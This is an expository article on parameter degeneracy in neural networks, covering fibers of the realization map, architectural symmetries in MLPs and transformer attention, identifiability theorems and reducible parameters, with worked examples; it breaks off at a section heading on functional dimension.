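# Parameter Degeneracies and Fibers in Neural Networks: Symmetries, Redundancies and Their Effect on Implicit Bias

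## How parameters map to functions, and what a fiber is

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, anywhere from two in the example below to many billions in a large language model. Training changes the parameters until the network's outputs fit some data. Usually, many different parameter settings compute exactly the same function. For example, swapping two hidden neurons together with all their connections changes the parameters but not the function. This redundancy is called parameter degeneracy. It matters because training adjusts the parameters, while the finished network's predictions depend only on the function. Some functions have far more parameter settings than others, or settings arranged differently in parameter space, and this may affect which function training reaches. Researchers still disagree about how large the effect is.

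The plainest architecture, the multilayer perceptron, alternates linear maps with a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$, the activation function, which acts on each coordinate separately:

$$f_\theta(x) = W_L\,\sigma(W_{L-1}\,\sigma(\cdots\sigma(W_1x)\cdots)).$$

The vector $\theta \in \mathbb{R}^N$ lists the entries of all the matrices, plus any constant offsets (biases). A common choice of $\sigma$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is $\max\{0,z\}$. The *realization map* $\rho$ sends each $\theta$ to the function $f_\theta$, and the *fiber* of a function $f$ is everything that lands on it:

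$$\rho^{-1}(f) = \{\theta : \rho(\theta) = f\}.$$

Two parameter vectors share a fiber only if their outputs agree on every possible input, including inputs that no dataset contains. Every parameter vector lies in exactly one fiber, so the fibers divide parameter space into disjoint pieces, one for each function the architecture can compute. The set of those functions is called the *neuromanifold*, although it often has singularities and so is not strictly a manifold (Marchetti, Shahverdi and colleagues, 2025, *Algebra Unveils Deep Learning*).

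The training loss $L(\theta)$ adds up, over the training examples, how far the network's output lies from the desired label. Trager, Kohn and Bruna (2019), in *Pure and Spurious Critical Points*, write it as a composition of two maps, one from parameters to functions and one from functions to a number. The second map is usually convex. The degeneracy comes from the first map, which is more complicated. Since the loss depends on the parameters only through the function they produce, it is constant on every fiber.

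Gradient flow is the idealized form of training, in which the parameters continuously follow the direction of steepest descent, $\dot\theta = -\nabla L(\theta)$. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic practical method, takes finite steps of size $\eta$ and computes each gradient on a small random batch of the data, so its path is jagged and noisy. When many functions fit the data equally well, the loss does not distinguish them, yet training still ends at one of them. The *implicit bias* of a training procedure is its preference among equally good fits without any explicit penalty. *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations* (Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) lists the parametrization among the causes of this bias, along with initialization, learning rate, batch sampling and noise.

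### The network f(x) = uvx

A network with two parameters, $u$ and $v$, illustrates nearly everything above. It has one input, one hidden unit without an activation function, one output and no biases, so $f(x) = uvx$. Parameter space is the plane, and the function depends only on the product $w = uv$.

When $w = 1$, the fiber is the hyperbola $uv = 1$, which contains points such as $(1,1)$, $(2,\tfrac12)$, $(100, 0.01)$, $(-1,-1)$ and $(-2,-\tfrac12)$. Its *dimension* is one because, at each point, the parameters can move in only one independent direction without changing the function. The fiber is also *disconnected*. Both parameters are positive on one branch and negative on the other, and a path between the branches would have to cross $u = 0$, where the product is 0 and the network computes a different function. Each branch extends to infinity at both ends. Every other nonzero $w$ also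 gives a two-branched hyperbola, with the branches in the other two quadrants if $w$ is negative.

When $w = 0$, either $u = 0$ or $v = 0$, so the fiber consists of the two coordinate axes. It still has dimension one, but it is now connected because the axes meet at the origin. The origin is a *singular point* because the fiber looks like a cross there, however closely one zooms in, rather than a smooth curve. The derivative of $uv$ is the vector $(v, u)$, which vanishes only at the origin. Wherever it is nonzero, the implicit function theorem guarantees that the fiber is a smooth curve nearby. A step of length 0.01 from $(1,1)$ can change $w$ by about 0.014, while a step of the same length from the origin changes it by at most 0.00005.

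The fiber has two connected pieces when $w \neq 0$ and one when $w = 0$. This is the smallest case of a theorem that Trager and colleagues prove about the fibers of linear networks of any depth and width.

A curve in the plane has no area, so to measure a fiber's volume we thicken it to include all parameters whose product lies within some tolerance $\varepsilon$ of $w$. The thickened fiber has infinite area for every $w$. *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries* (Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues, 2026) uses coordinates that show why. Away from the axes, it describes a point by its product $w$ and its position along the branch, $a = \tfrac12\log|u/v|$. In these coordinates the area element $du\,dv$ becomes $dw\,da$. The area over a small interval of $w$ is therefore proportional to the interval's length times the range of $a$, and $a$ runs from minus to plus infinity.

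So a comparison of volumes needs a cutoff. Suppose we keep only the square where $|u|$ and $|v|$ are at most 1, and set $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Integration gives an area of about 0.028 around the fiber of $w = \tfrac12$ and about 0.22 around the fiber of $w = 0$, eight times as much. The parameters of this little network lean heavily toward the zero function, at least if one draws them uniformly from that square. The qualification is serious, because the square contains no parameters at all for $w = 2$, and a larger one would. Any claim that one function "has more volume" than another carries a cutoff of this kind with it, whether from a prior distribution, a penalty on large weights or the finite reach of training. (How the areas shrink as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero is the business of the learning coefficient, in a later section.)

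Position within a fiber can also affect training. Let the loss be $L = \tfrac12(uv-1)^2$. The points $(0,0)$ and $(2,0)$ both compute the zero function and have loss $\tfrac12$. At $(2,0)$ the gradient is $(0,-2)$, so gradient flow moves away immediately, but at the origin the gradient is zero, so gradient flow never leaves. Trager and colleagues call the origin a spurious critical point because it comes from the parametrization, and the loss as a function of the product $uv$ has no critical point at zero.

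In small ReLU networks, the differences between fibers are, if anything, larger than in the linear toy model, since fibers of a single architecture can differ in dimension and not only in connectedness. *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues, 2022) studies a seven-parameter network with one input, two hidden units and one output, with ReLU applied to the output too. In one region of parameter space, the function's graph is described by five numbers that can vary independently (two bends, two slopes and a height), so the fiber near such a parameter has dimension $7 - 5 = 2$. In another region, one hidden unit contributes only where the output ReLU returns zero. The function then depends only on one bend and one slope, so the fiber has dimension $7 - 2 = 5$.

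### Symmetries and orbits

The quickest way to find points of a fiber is to apply a symmetry to a point already in it. A *functional symmetry* is an invertible transformation of the parameters that leaves the function unchanged on every input. For $f(x) = uvx$, one such symmetry multiplies $u$ by some $c \neq 0$ and divides $v$ by $c$. Standard architectures have many such symmetries, which the next section describes. The *orbit* of a parameter vector under a group of symmetries is the set of all points to which the group's elements map it.

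Every orbit lies inside a fiber, but a fiber can contain more than one orbit. The hyperbola $uv = 1$ is a single orbit if $c$ can be any nonzero number. If $c$ must be positive, as in the rescaling of ReLU neurons, each branch is a separate orbit. The cross $uv = 0$, which is the fiber of the zero function, contains several orbits in either case, because rescaling leaves the origin fixed and moves $(1,0)$ along the $u$-axis without ever reaching the origin. When all nonzero $c$ are allowed, its three orbits are the origin, the rest of the $u$-axis, and the rest of the $v$-axis.

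Grigsby and colleagues show that, in general, no group of continuous, invertible, function-preserving maps is large enough to make every fiber a single orbit. Their example is a single ReLU neuron, $\sigma(ax+b)$. The parameters $(a,b) = (0,0)$ and $(0,-1)$ both compute the zero function. Parameters close to $(0,-1)$ all compute functions that are zero on a fixed interval around $x = 0$, but some parameters arbitrarily close to $(0,0)$, such as $(0, 0.001)$, compute a positive constant. Such a map therefore can't send one point to the other, because it would have to match the functions computed near each. Continuity is essential because without it one could define a "symmetry" that swaps any two points in the same fiber and fixes everything else, and every fiber would trivially be an orbit.

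A *loss symmetry* has to preserve only the loss, so it may move a parameter out of its fiber, which a functional symmetry never does. Every functional symmetry is a loss symmetry, but Nguyen and Montúfar (2026) note in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* that the converse fails in general. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) give an example from self-supervised learning in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. The network is linear, $f(x) = Wx$, and its loss depends on the outputs only through inner products $f(x)^\top f(x')$ between pairs of examples. Multiplying $W$ on the left by a rotation matrix rotates every output vector in the same way, which changes the function but preserves the inner products and therefore the loss.

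### Agreement on the training data, and minimum loss

Training evaluates the function at only finitely many inputs. The set of parameters that give the same outputs as a given $\theta$ on those inputs contains the whole fiber of $\theta$ and is usually much larger. For $f(x) = uvx$, however, the two sets coincide if the single training input is $x = 1$, because the output there determines $w = uv$ and therefore the whole function. If the only training input is $x = 0$, all parameters in the plane give the same output.

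Parameters that fit every training label exactly make up the *interpolating set*. Under squared error, this is the set of minimum loss whenever it isn't empty. In other cases the two sets can differ. If the input $x = 1$ appears twice in the data, labeled 0 and 2, no parameter interpolates, but the squared error is smallest on the hyperbola $uv = 1$. For a single example with the logistic loss $\log(1 + e^{-uv})$, which is common in classification, the loss keeps falling as $uv$ grows and never reaches a minimum, so the set of minimum loss is empty.

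Adding a single hidden unit can turn a finite fiber into an infinite one. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (2020) studies a shallow ReLU network whose only parameters are the weight vectors of its hidden units, trained to reproduce another network of the same form. When both networks have $n$ hidden units, the loss has $n!$ isolated global minima, one for each ordering of the units. The set of these minima is both the fiber of the target function and a single orbit under permutations. With one more unit in the trained network, there are infinitely many minima, because two units can together compute the same function as one: $\sigma(\alpha z) + \sigma((1-\alpha)z) = \sigma(z)$ for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

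With a finite training set, the global minima generally include parameters whose functions are wrong away from the training data. *Geometry and Local Recovery of Global Minima of Two-layer Neural Networks* (2023) distinguishes these from the "perfect" global minima, which recover the target function and so form its fiber. It describes the perfect minima as several branches within the full set of global minima.

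### Counting dimensions

How large is the interpolating set of a network with more parameters than data? Cooper (2018), in *The Loss Landscape of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, gives the standard answer. With $N$ parameters and $n$ training examples that each have a single number as label, the set generically has dimension

$$N - n.$$

The proof uses the map $H$ from $\mathbb{R}^N$ to $\mathbb{R}^n$ whose components are the $n$ errors $f_\theta(x_i) - y_i$. The interpolating set is where $H = 0$. If the derivative of $H$ has full rank $n$ at every point of this set, each equation removes one dimension and the set is a smooth manifold of dimension $N - n$. If it doesn't, Sard's theorem implies that almost every value near zero avoids the problem, so shifting the labels by an arbitrarily small value of this kind fixes it. *The Critical Locus of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Cooper,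 2020) restates the result for networks with $b$ outputs, where the dimension is $N - bn$. For example, a network with two million parameters and ten outputs, fitted exactly to 50,000 images, would have an interpolating set of 1.5 million dimensions.

The activation function must be smooth, which ReLU is not, but the same count holds locally wherever the outputs vary smoothly with the parameters and the constraints are independent. The manifold may be disconnected or empty, though Cooper rules out the empty case for certain smoothed variants of ReLU when the last hidden layer has more units than there are examples.

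The theorem's conclusion holds only generically, so it can fail for particular datasets. Fitting $f(x) = uvx$ to the single example $(1, 0)$ gives the cross $uv = 0$, which is not a manifold, while changing the label to 0.001 gives a hyperbola, which is. For $f(x) = u_1u_2u_3x$ and the examples $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$, the count predicts dimension $3 - 2 = 1$. The interpolating set is actually the surface $u_1u_2u_3 = 1$, which has dimension two, because both examples impose the same constraint. If the second label changes slightly, no parameters fit both examples. The theorem permits both outcomes, but the case it treats as exceptional arises naturally whenever the labels come from a function the network can compute. The fiber of that function then lies inside the interpolating set however much data one adds.

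The count also shows how much freedom the training data leaves for implicit bias. In the seven-parameter ReLU network, the parameters that fit three training points, one on each straight piece of the graph, form a set of dimension $7 - 3 = 4$ near a parameter of the first kind. Two of the four directions run along the fiber and leave the function unchanged. The other two change the function but keep it fitting all three points.

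## Symmetries built into common architectures

Most known functional symmetries come from one construction. Take a network with a single hidden layer of $h$ units, $f(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1x + b_1) + b_2$, and multiply the weights and biases that enter the hidden layer by an invertible $h \times h$ matrix $g$. The activation function then acts on $gz$ instead of $z$. If some invertible matrix $\tilde g$ satisfies $\sigma(gz) = \tilde g\,\sigma(z)$ for every $z$, the next layer can cancel the change, and the function stays the same on every input:

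$$(W_1,\ b_1,\ W_2,\ b_2) \mapsto (gW_1,\ gb_1,\ W_2\tilde g^{-1},\ b_2).$$

Zhao and colleagues state this rule in general form. Which matrices $g$ qualify depends only on the activation function. In the table, a hidden unit has incoming weights $w$, bias $b$ and outgoing weight vector $v$.

| Activation | Matrices $g$ that qualify | Effect on the units | Size of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any function applied to every unit alike | permutation matrices | two units trade their $(w, b, v)$ | discrete, $h!$ elements |
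| Odd functions such as tanh | diagonal, entries $\pm 1$ | $(w, b, v) \mapsto (-w, -b, -v)$ | discrete, $2^h$ elements |
| ReLU | diagonal, entries $c > 0$ | $(w, b, v) \mapsto (cw, cb, v/c)$ | continuous, $h$ directions |
| Powers $z^r$ | diagonal, entries $c \neq 0$ | $(w, b, v) \mapsto (cw, cb, v/c^r)$ | continuous, $h$ directions |
| None (linear layers) | all invertible matrices | the units mix freely | continuous, $h^2$ directions |

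In a deeper network, the rule applies to each hidden layer separately, so the numbers of discrete copies multiply and the numbers of continuous directions add.

In a network with three tanh units, each unit contributes $v\tanh(wx+b)$, which equals $(-v)\tanh(-wx-b)$ because tanh is odd. Each unit's signs can be flipped independently and the units can be put in any order, so the network has $2^3 \cdot 3! = 48$ equivalent copies, provided that no unit is zero and no two are equal up to sign. With 100 units there are about $10^{188}$ copies, but they are isolated points and don't add to the dimension of the fiber. The logistic sigmoid $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ isn't odd, but it satisfies $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$, so a sign flip also works there if the next layer's bias absorbs the constant: $(w, b, v, b_2) \mapsto (-w, -b, -v, b_2 + v)$.

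A ReLU network has one continuous rescaling direction per hidden unit. For example, $2\,\sigma(3x)$ and $6\,\sigma(x)$ are the same function. The scaling factor must be positive because $\sigma(-z)$ is not a multiple of $\sigma(z)$. A ReLU classifier with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 512 units and 10 outputs has 669,706 parameters and 1,024 rescaling directions, which is about 0.15% of the parameter count.

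Many recent language models instead use gated hidden layers, which compute $W_3(\phi(W_1x) \odot W_2x)$, where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The function $\phi$ is usually smooth and does not commute with rescaling. But multiplying a row of $W_2$ by any $c \neq 0$ and dividing the matching column of $W_3$ by $c$ leaves the output unchanged, so each hidden unit again has one direction in parameter space along which the network computes the same function.

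The whole group of invertible $h \times h$ matrices acts on two consecutive linear layers with $h$ hidden units between them, by $(W_1, W_2) \mapsto (gW_1, W_2g^{-1})$. The network $f(x) = uvx$ is the case $h = 1$. The action gives $h^2$ independent directions as long as one of the two matrices has rank $h$. If the product $W_2W_1$ has rank $h$, any two factorizations of it through $h$ hidden units differ by exactly one such $g$, so without biases the orbit is the entire fiber. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way of fine-tuning large models, has this symmetry because it trains two thin matrices that, as Nguyen and Montúfar point out, enter the network only through their product. An adapter of rank 16 therefore has 256 redundant directions for every weight matrix it modifies.

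Normalization layers produce a symmetry that needs no compensation in the next layer. Batch normalization subtracts from each unit's input its mean over a batch of examples and divides by its standard deviation. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights by $c > 0$ multiplies both statistics by $c$, and the factor cancels:

$$w \mapsto cw.$$

This again gives one continuous direction per unit. Layer normalization computes its statistics across the units for one example at a time, so it cancels only a common factor applied to the whole preceding weight matrix. Implementations usually add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, which makes both symmetries slightly inexact. The softmax function, $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, turns a classifier's outputs into probabilities. Adding the same number to every $z_i$ leaves these probabilities unchanged, so adding the same vector to every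 row of the last weight matrix does too.

### Attention heads

The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, represents each token (a word or part of one) as a vector of some width $d$. Its attention layers move information between tokens through several *heads* working in parallel. With the token vectors as the rows of a matrix $X$, a head of width $d_h$ computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(XW_QW_K^\top X^\top\right)XW_VW_O.$$

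The query and key matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine how strongly each token draws on every other token. The value and output matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it receives. (The formula leaves out a constant factor inside the softmax, which the weights can absorb.) The layer adds up its heads, so reordering them is a discrete symmetry, just as for hidden neurons. Inside each head, the weights appear only in the products $W_QW_K^\top$ and $W_VW_O$, and each product allows a change of basis:

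$$(W_Q, W_K) \mapsto (W_QM,\ W_KM^{-\top}), \qquad (W_V, W_O) \mapsto (W_VN,\ N^{-1}W_O),$$

where $M$ and $N$ are any invertible $d_h \times d_h$ matrices. Both symmetries are continuous, with $d_h^2$ directions each.

For a head of width 64 in a model of width 768, that makes $2 \cdot 64^2 = 8{,}192$ redundant directions. The head's four matrices hold $4 \cdot 768 \cdot 64 = 196{,}608$ weights, so the redundant share is 1/24, or about 4%. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (Morrow, 2026) shows that when $H$ heads divide the model's width equally, the redundant share of the attention weights is $1/(2H)$. For a single head of full width, the share would be half. Morrow suggests that splitting attention into many heads may help partly because it leaves more effective parameters out of the same total. The arithmetic is sound, but the suggestion is untested.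 Splitting also changes which functions the layer can compute, as Morrow acknowledges, and no experiment in the paper separates the two effects.

Biases add a little more redundancy. A key bias $b_K$ adds the same number to all of a query's scores, which doesn't change the softmax output, so $b_K$ has no effect in plain attention. Since each token's attention weights sum to one, a value bias adds the same vector to every token's output, which the layer's output bias could do instead.

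*Transformer models are gauge invariant* (van Nierop, 2024) counts 1,473,409 redundant directions of these kinds in the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, each of width 64. That is 1.3% of the 117 million parameters it counts. Changes of basis inside heads account for $2 \cdot 12 \cdot 12 \cdot 64^2 = 1{,}179{,}648$ of these directions, and rotations of the token vectors account for the remaining 293,761. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the running vector of each token, so the same rotation has to apply throughout the model, and every matrix that reads from or writes to these vectors has to rotate to match.

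This second term is less secure than the first. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) note in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that the rotation is an exact symmetry for models that use RMSNorm, which divides each vector by its root mean square, but that models with layer normalization, such as GPT-2, must be rewritten before it applies. Without the second term, the share falls to about 1%. Either way, the built-in continuous symmetries account for very little of the compressibility observed in trained networks. Morrow makes a similar comparison with the "lottery ticket" experiments of Frankle and Carbin, in which 10 to 20% of the weights were enough to train a good network. The comparison is loose, since pruning a network usually changes its function somewhat, but the gap is large.

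### Rotary embeddings and grouped queries

The attention formula above does not use the order of the tokens, so models have to supply position separately. The original transformer added a fixed vector for each position to the token vectors. This only shifts the input, and Tran and colleagues show that it leaves the symmetries of the attention layer unchanged.

Most recent language models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE) instead. These split the $d_h$ coordinates of a head into $d_h/2$ planes and rotate each plane at its own speed as the distance between tokens grows. The score between tokens at positions $m$ and $n$ becomes $x_mW_QR_{m-n}W_K^\top x_n^\top$, where $R_{m-n}$ is the rotation. After a query-key change of basis, the middle of this expression is

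$$W_Q\,M R_{m-n} M^{-1}\,W_K^\top.$$

The matrix $M$ now cancels only if it commutes with every rotation $R_{m-n}$, so it must rotate and scale each plane separately. This leaves two free parameters per plane, or $d_h$ in total, down from $d_h^2$. Tran and colleagues prove that these are the only query-key symmetries apart from reordering heads. Their proof assumes that all four matrices of each head have rank $d_h$ and that the heads' score matrices are nonzero and distinct. The value-output symmetry is unchanged because there is no rotation between $W_V$ and $W_O$.

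For the head of width 64, the number of query-key directions falls from 4,096 to 64, and the redundant share falls from about 4% to about 2%. The count of 64 holds only if each plane has a different speed. According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), if $m$ planes share a speed, all invertible complex $m \times m$ matrices act on them together, so two such planes have eight directions instead of four.

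Van Nierop's figure of 201 million redundant directions for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model includes about 84 million query-key changes of basis. But LLaMA uses RoPE, which reduces those 84 million to about 0.66 million.

RoPE attention has a smaller symmetry group than ordinary attention, and therefore smaller fibers, so with the same number of parameters its set of functions has more dimensions. Tran and colleagues also conclude that it represents a strictly larger class of functions, but having more dimensions doesn't imply that the set contains every function ordinary attention can represent. A rotary head cannot give two tokens the same nonzero score at every distance, which an ordinary head does automatically.

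Grouped-query attention, another common modification, saves memory by letting several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. If a group's key matrix changes basis, all the queries in the group have to change with it:

$$(Q_1, \dots, Q_k, K) \mapsto (Q_1S, \dots, Q_kS,\ KS^{-\top}),$$

and the shared value matrix and the group's output matrices transform in the same way. So there is one pair of invertible matrices per group, where ordinary attention has one pair per head. Nguyen and Montúfar prove that these transformations give every functionally equivalent parameter in a neighborhood of the starting point, if all the matrices have full rank and the products $Q_iK^\top$ are all different. Their proof is for attention without RoPE.

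Suppose the 12 heads of the earlier example form four groups of three. The redundant directions in the layer drop from 98,304 to 32,768, while its weights drop from about 2.36 million to 1.57 million, so the redundant share of the layer's dimensions halves to about 2%. Adding RoPE lowers it to about 1%. Grouping also reduces the discrete symmetries, from the $12!$ (about 479 million) orderings of independent heads to $4! \cdot (3!)^4 = 31{,}104$, because a query head can move only within its group or along with the whole group.

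### When these symmetries make up the whole fiber

To show that a fiber has no points beyond those that these symmetries produce takes an identifiability theorem, and the oldest complete ones concern tanh. Héctor Sussmann (1992), in *Uniqueness of the Weights for Minimal Feedforward Nets with a Given Input-Output Map*, settled the case of one hidden layer and a single output. He assumes three things:

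- every hidden unit has at least one nonzero incoming weight;
- every hidden unit has a nonzero outgoing weight;
- no two hidden units have the same incoming weights and bias, or exactly opposite ones.

If two such networks compute the same function, they have the same number of hidden units and differ only by permutations and sign flips of those units. The fiber of such a network with three hidden units therefore has exactly 48 points. When one of the conditions fails, a smaller network can compute the same function, and the fiber is much larger. The next section covers these reducible parameters.

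The proof relies on the hidden units of such a network and the constant function being linearly independent, meaning that no weighted sum of them is zero everywhere unless all the weights are zero. Complex numbers give a quick way to see this. If the input moves along a straight line, unit $i$ computes $\tanh(a_it + c_i)$ for a real number $t$. For almost every choice of line, no $a_i$ is zero and no two units become equal or opposite. The function $\tanh z$ becomes infinite at $z = \pm i\pi/2, \pm 3i\pi/2$ and so on, so when $t$ takes complex values, unit $i$ has its infinities, or poles, on the vertical line with real part $-c_i/a_i$. The closest ones lie at distance $\pi/(2|a_i|)$ from the real axis.

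Suppose a weighted sum of units and a constant is zero everywhere. Among the units whose poles lie on the same vertical line, the one with the largest $|a_i|$ has a pole closer to the real axis than any pole of the other units. No other term in the sum can cancel that pole, so the unit's coefficient must be zero. Removing the unit and repeating the argument shows that every coefficient is zero.

Uniqueness follows from subtracting two networks that compute the same function. The difference is a weighted sum of tanh units with nonzero outgoing weights, yet it is zero everywhere. By linear independence, this is possible only if each unit of one network matches a unit of the other up to sign, and their outgoing weights match up to the same sign.

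Charles Fefferman (1994), in *Reconstructing a Neural Net from Its Output*, extended the result to fully connected tanh networks of any depth, again by studying where the function becomes infinite for complex inputs. The pattern of these poles is far more intricate in deeper networks, so his conditions are stronger. All weights and biases must be nonzero, the biases within a layer must differ in absolute value, and the ratio of the weights from one unit to any two units in the next layer must not equal a fraction with a small denominator. Almost every parameter vector satisfies these conditions. When they hold, the function determines the number of layers, their widths and, up to permutations and sign flips, the weights.

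Verner Vlačić and Helmut Bölcskei (2021), in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, asked what happens for other activation functions. They start from the *affine symmetries* of $\sigma$, which are relations of the form

$$\sum_s \alpha_s\,\sigma(\beta_st + \gamma_s) = \zeta \quad \text{for every } t,$$

with a constant $\zeta$. For tanh, the basic relation is $\tanh(t) + \tanh(-t) = 0$, which gives the sign flip. Other functions have richer ones. The clipped ReLU $\sigma(t) = \min\{1, \max\{0, t\}\}$ satisfies $2\sigma(t) = \sigma(2t) + \sigma(2t-1)$, so one unit can become two and the function no longer determines even the width.

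Their theorem applies to networks whose units cannot be merged using such a relation. Rewriting one of these networks with the relations produces all the others that compute the same function, unless some network without internal symmetries computes the zero function. They prove that no such network exists for a class of activations that includes tanh. The result doesn't need Fefferman's conditions on individual weights, and it covers networks with missing connections. ReLU also satisfies many affine relations, but its identifiability is more complicated and is covered with the redundancies in the next section.

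### Polynomial activations

With polynomial activations, whether permutation and rescaling account for the whole fiber depends on the degree as well as the widths. For example, two hidden units with the activation $z^2$ can compute $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ directly or as $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)^2 + \tfrac12(x_1-x_2)^2$. The second form comes from rotating the axes by 45°, and any other angle that isn't a multiple of 90° also gives a representation that permutation and rescaling can't produce from the first. With two units and the activation $z^3$, permutation and rescaling give every representation of $x_1^3 + x_2^3$.

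In *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025) study networks with power activations. They prove that permutation and rescaling generate the whole fiber of almost every parameter vector if the layer widths are at least two and never increase from the input to the last hidden layer. The activations must have degree at least two, and at least three in the last hidden layer if the network has a single output. The widths may also increase, provided they do not grow too fast relative to the degrees.

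A polynomial with several terms usually destroys the rescaling symmetry. For a unit with $\sigma(z) = z^2 + z^3$, scaling the incoming weight by $c$ would require dividing the outgoing weight by $c^2$ to preserve the quadratic term and by $c^3$ to preserve the cubic one, so $c$ must equal 1. Shahverdi, Marchetti and Kohn (2025) extend this to deep networks without biases in *Learning on a Razor's Edge*. They prove that if every layer before the output has width greater than one and the activation is a generic polynomial of sufficiently high degree, almost every parameter vector has a finite fiber. The set of functions then has as many dimensions as the network has parameters.

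Their proof chooses a polynomial with widely spaced powers, so that parts of the network's output coincide with the outputs of power-activation networks that have the same weights. Any equivalent parameter vector must therefore lie in the fibers of all those networks at once, and only finitely many rescalings meet this condition. The theorem does not establish that the finite set contains only permutations. It also requires a polynomial of very high degree, with a bound of about $4 \times 10^{16}$ for two hidden layers of ten units each. Shahverdi and colleagues expect the true requirement to be far lower. For single-channel convolutional networks, they prove the stronger result that almost every function comes from exactly one parameter vector. These networks slide one small filter across the input, so the units' positions fix their order and the units cannot be permuted.

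### Attention layers and whole transformers

For attention, the argument has the same structure as Sussmann's. Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, first show that heads are linearly independent. Write $A_i$ for the query-key product of head $i$ and $B_i$ for its value-output product. If the $A_i$ are all different and

$$\sum_i \mathrm{softmax}(XA_iX^\top)\,XB_i = 0$$

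for sequences $X$ of every length, then every $B_i$ is zero. Subtracting two equivalent layers therefore matches up their heads, with equal $A_i$ and equal $B_i$. The factorization fact from linear layers does the rest, because two full-rank factorizations of the same product differ only by an invertible matrix.

The resulting theorem covers one layer of ordinary attention without position encodings inside the scores. It requires that heads be no wider than the model, that the products have rank equal to the head width, and that no two heads have the same query-key product. Under these conditions, head permutation and the two changes of basis account for the entire fiber. Random initialization satisfies the conditions with probability one. If two heads share the same $A$, the function depends only on the sum of their $B$ matrices, and the fiber gains directions that the listed symmetries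 do not produce.

Extending these results to a whole transformer requires knowing that its overall function determines each layer's function. Nguyen and Montúfar prove that if it does, the continuous symmetries of the whole are exactly those of its parts. The condition fails for stacked linear layers, since $W_2W_1$ determines neither factor. Nobody has proved it for deep softmax attention. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) lists the identifiability of deep attention networks as an open problem and cites a positive result only for a single-head model without the softmax. For a model such as GPT-2, the 1.18 million directions inside its heads are therefore a lower bound on the dimension of a typical fiber, with no matching upper bound.

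## Redundancy that holds only at particular parameters

Permutations, sign flips and rescalings apply to every parameter vector of an architecture, but some vectors have further redundancy. In tanh networks, these are the *reducible* vectors, which violate at least one of Sussmann's three conditions.

Take a network with one input, one output and three tanh units,

$$f(x) = v_1\tanh(w_1x+b_1) + v_2\tanh(w_2x+b_2) + v_3\tanh(w_3x+b_3) + c,$$

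and a function that needs only two of them. The third unit can be redundant in three ways:

- Its outgoing weight $v_3$ is zero. The function then doesn't depend on $w_3$ or $b_3$, so both are free and these parameters form a plane.
- Its incoming weight $w_3$ is zero. The unit contributes the constant $v_3\tanh b_3$, and $c$ can compensate for any change in it. Both $v_3$ and $b_3$ are free, which gives a curved surface.
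- Its incoming weight and bias equal those of another unit, say $(w_3,b_3) = (w_1,b_1)$. Only the sum $v_1+v_3$ matters, so these parameters form a line. If the incoming weights and biases are opposite instead, only $v_1-v_3$ matters.

The fiber consists of 24 planes, 24 curved surfaces and 48 lines, counting all reorderings and sign flips. There are no other pieces, because distinct tanh units are linearly independent. By comparison, the fiber of an irreducible three-unit function consists of 48 isolated points. The pieces intersect. For example, the line where units 1 and 3 share their incoming weights meets the plane $v_3 = 0$ at a single point, and the fiber is singular there.

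In larger layers, a redundant unit frees more parameters. With 784 inputs and 10 outputs, a unit with zero outgoing weights frees 785 parameters, a constant unit frees 11 and a duplicate frees 10. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) catalog such redundancies for networks with one hidden layer in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*. Two spare units can also form a "zero group", in which they share their incoming weights and their outgoing weights cancel. Both units can be strongly active, with large incoming and outgoing weights, and together contribute nothing to the output.

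All these cases require some weights to satisfy an equation exactly, so a random draw of the parameters produces them with probability zero. In ReLU networks with two or more hidden layers, satisfying certain inequalities is enough to create extra redundancy, so it occurs with positive probability.

### Reversing a ReLU unit

With a single hidden layer, ReLU networks still behave much like tanh networks. They do have one new kind of redundancy, which comes from the identity

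$$\sigma(z) = \tfrac12|z| + \tfrac12 z.$$

The absolute value is the same for $z$ and $-z$. Reversing a unit, so that it is active on the other side of its kink, therefore changes its output only by the linear term $z$. If several units are reversed together and their linear terms cancel, the function stays the same. For example,

$$\sigma(x) - 2\sigma(x-1) + \sigma(x-2) = \sigma(-x) - 2\sigma(1-x) + \sigma(2-x).$$

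Both sides describe a triangular bump between 0 and 2, one built from the left and the other from the right. No permutation or positive rescaling turns one set of weights into the other. A redundancy that these two operations don't account for is a *hidden symmetry*.

Theiss and colleagues use the same decomposition to decide when two such networks are equivalent. They scale each unit's incoming weights and bias to length one, group the units by the location of their kinks, and add up the outgoing weights in each group. Two networks are equivalent exactly when these totals agree at every location and the remaining linear and constant terms also agree. These conditions describe the entire fiber because absolute values with different kinks are linearly independent, even after adding linear terms.

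For almost every parameter vector, all the kinks are in different places and no group of linear terms cancels, so the only redundancies are permutation and rescaling. Zhao and colleagues summarize a 2020 theorem by Petzka, Trimmel and Sminchisescu as needing only the first condition. The bump shows that the second is also necessary, because its three kinks are all in different places.

### Functional dimension

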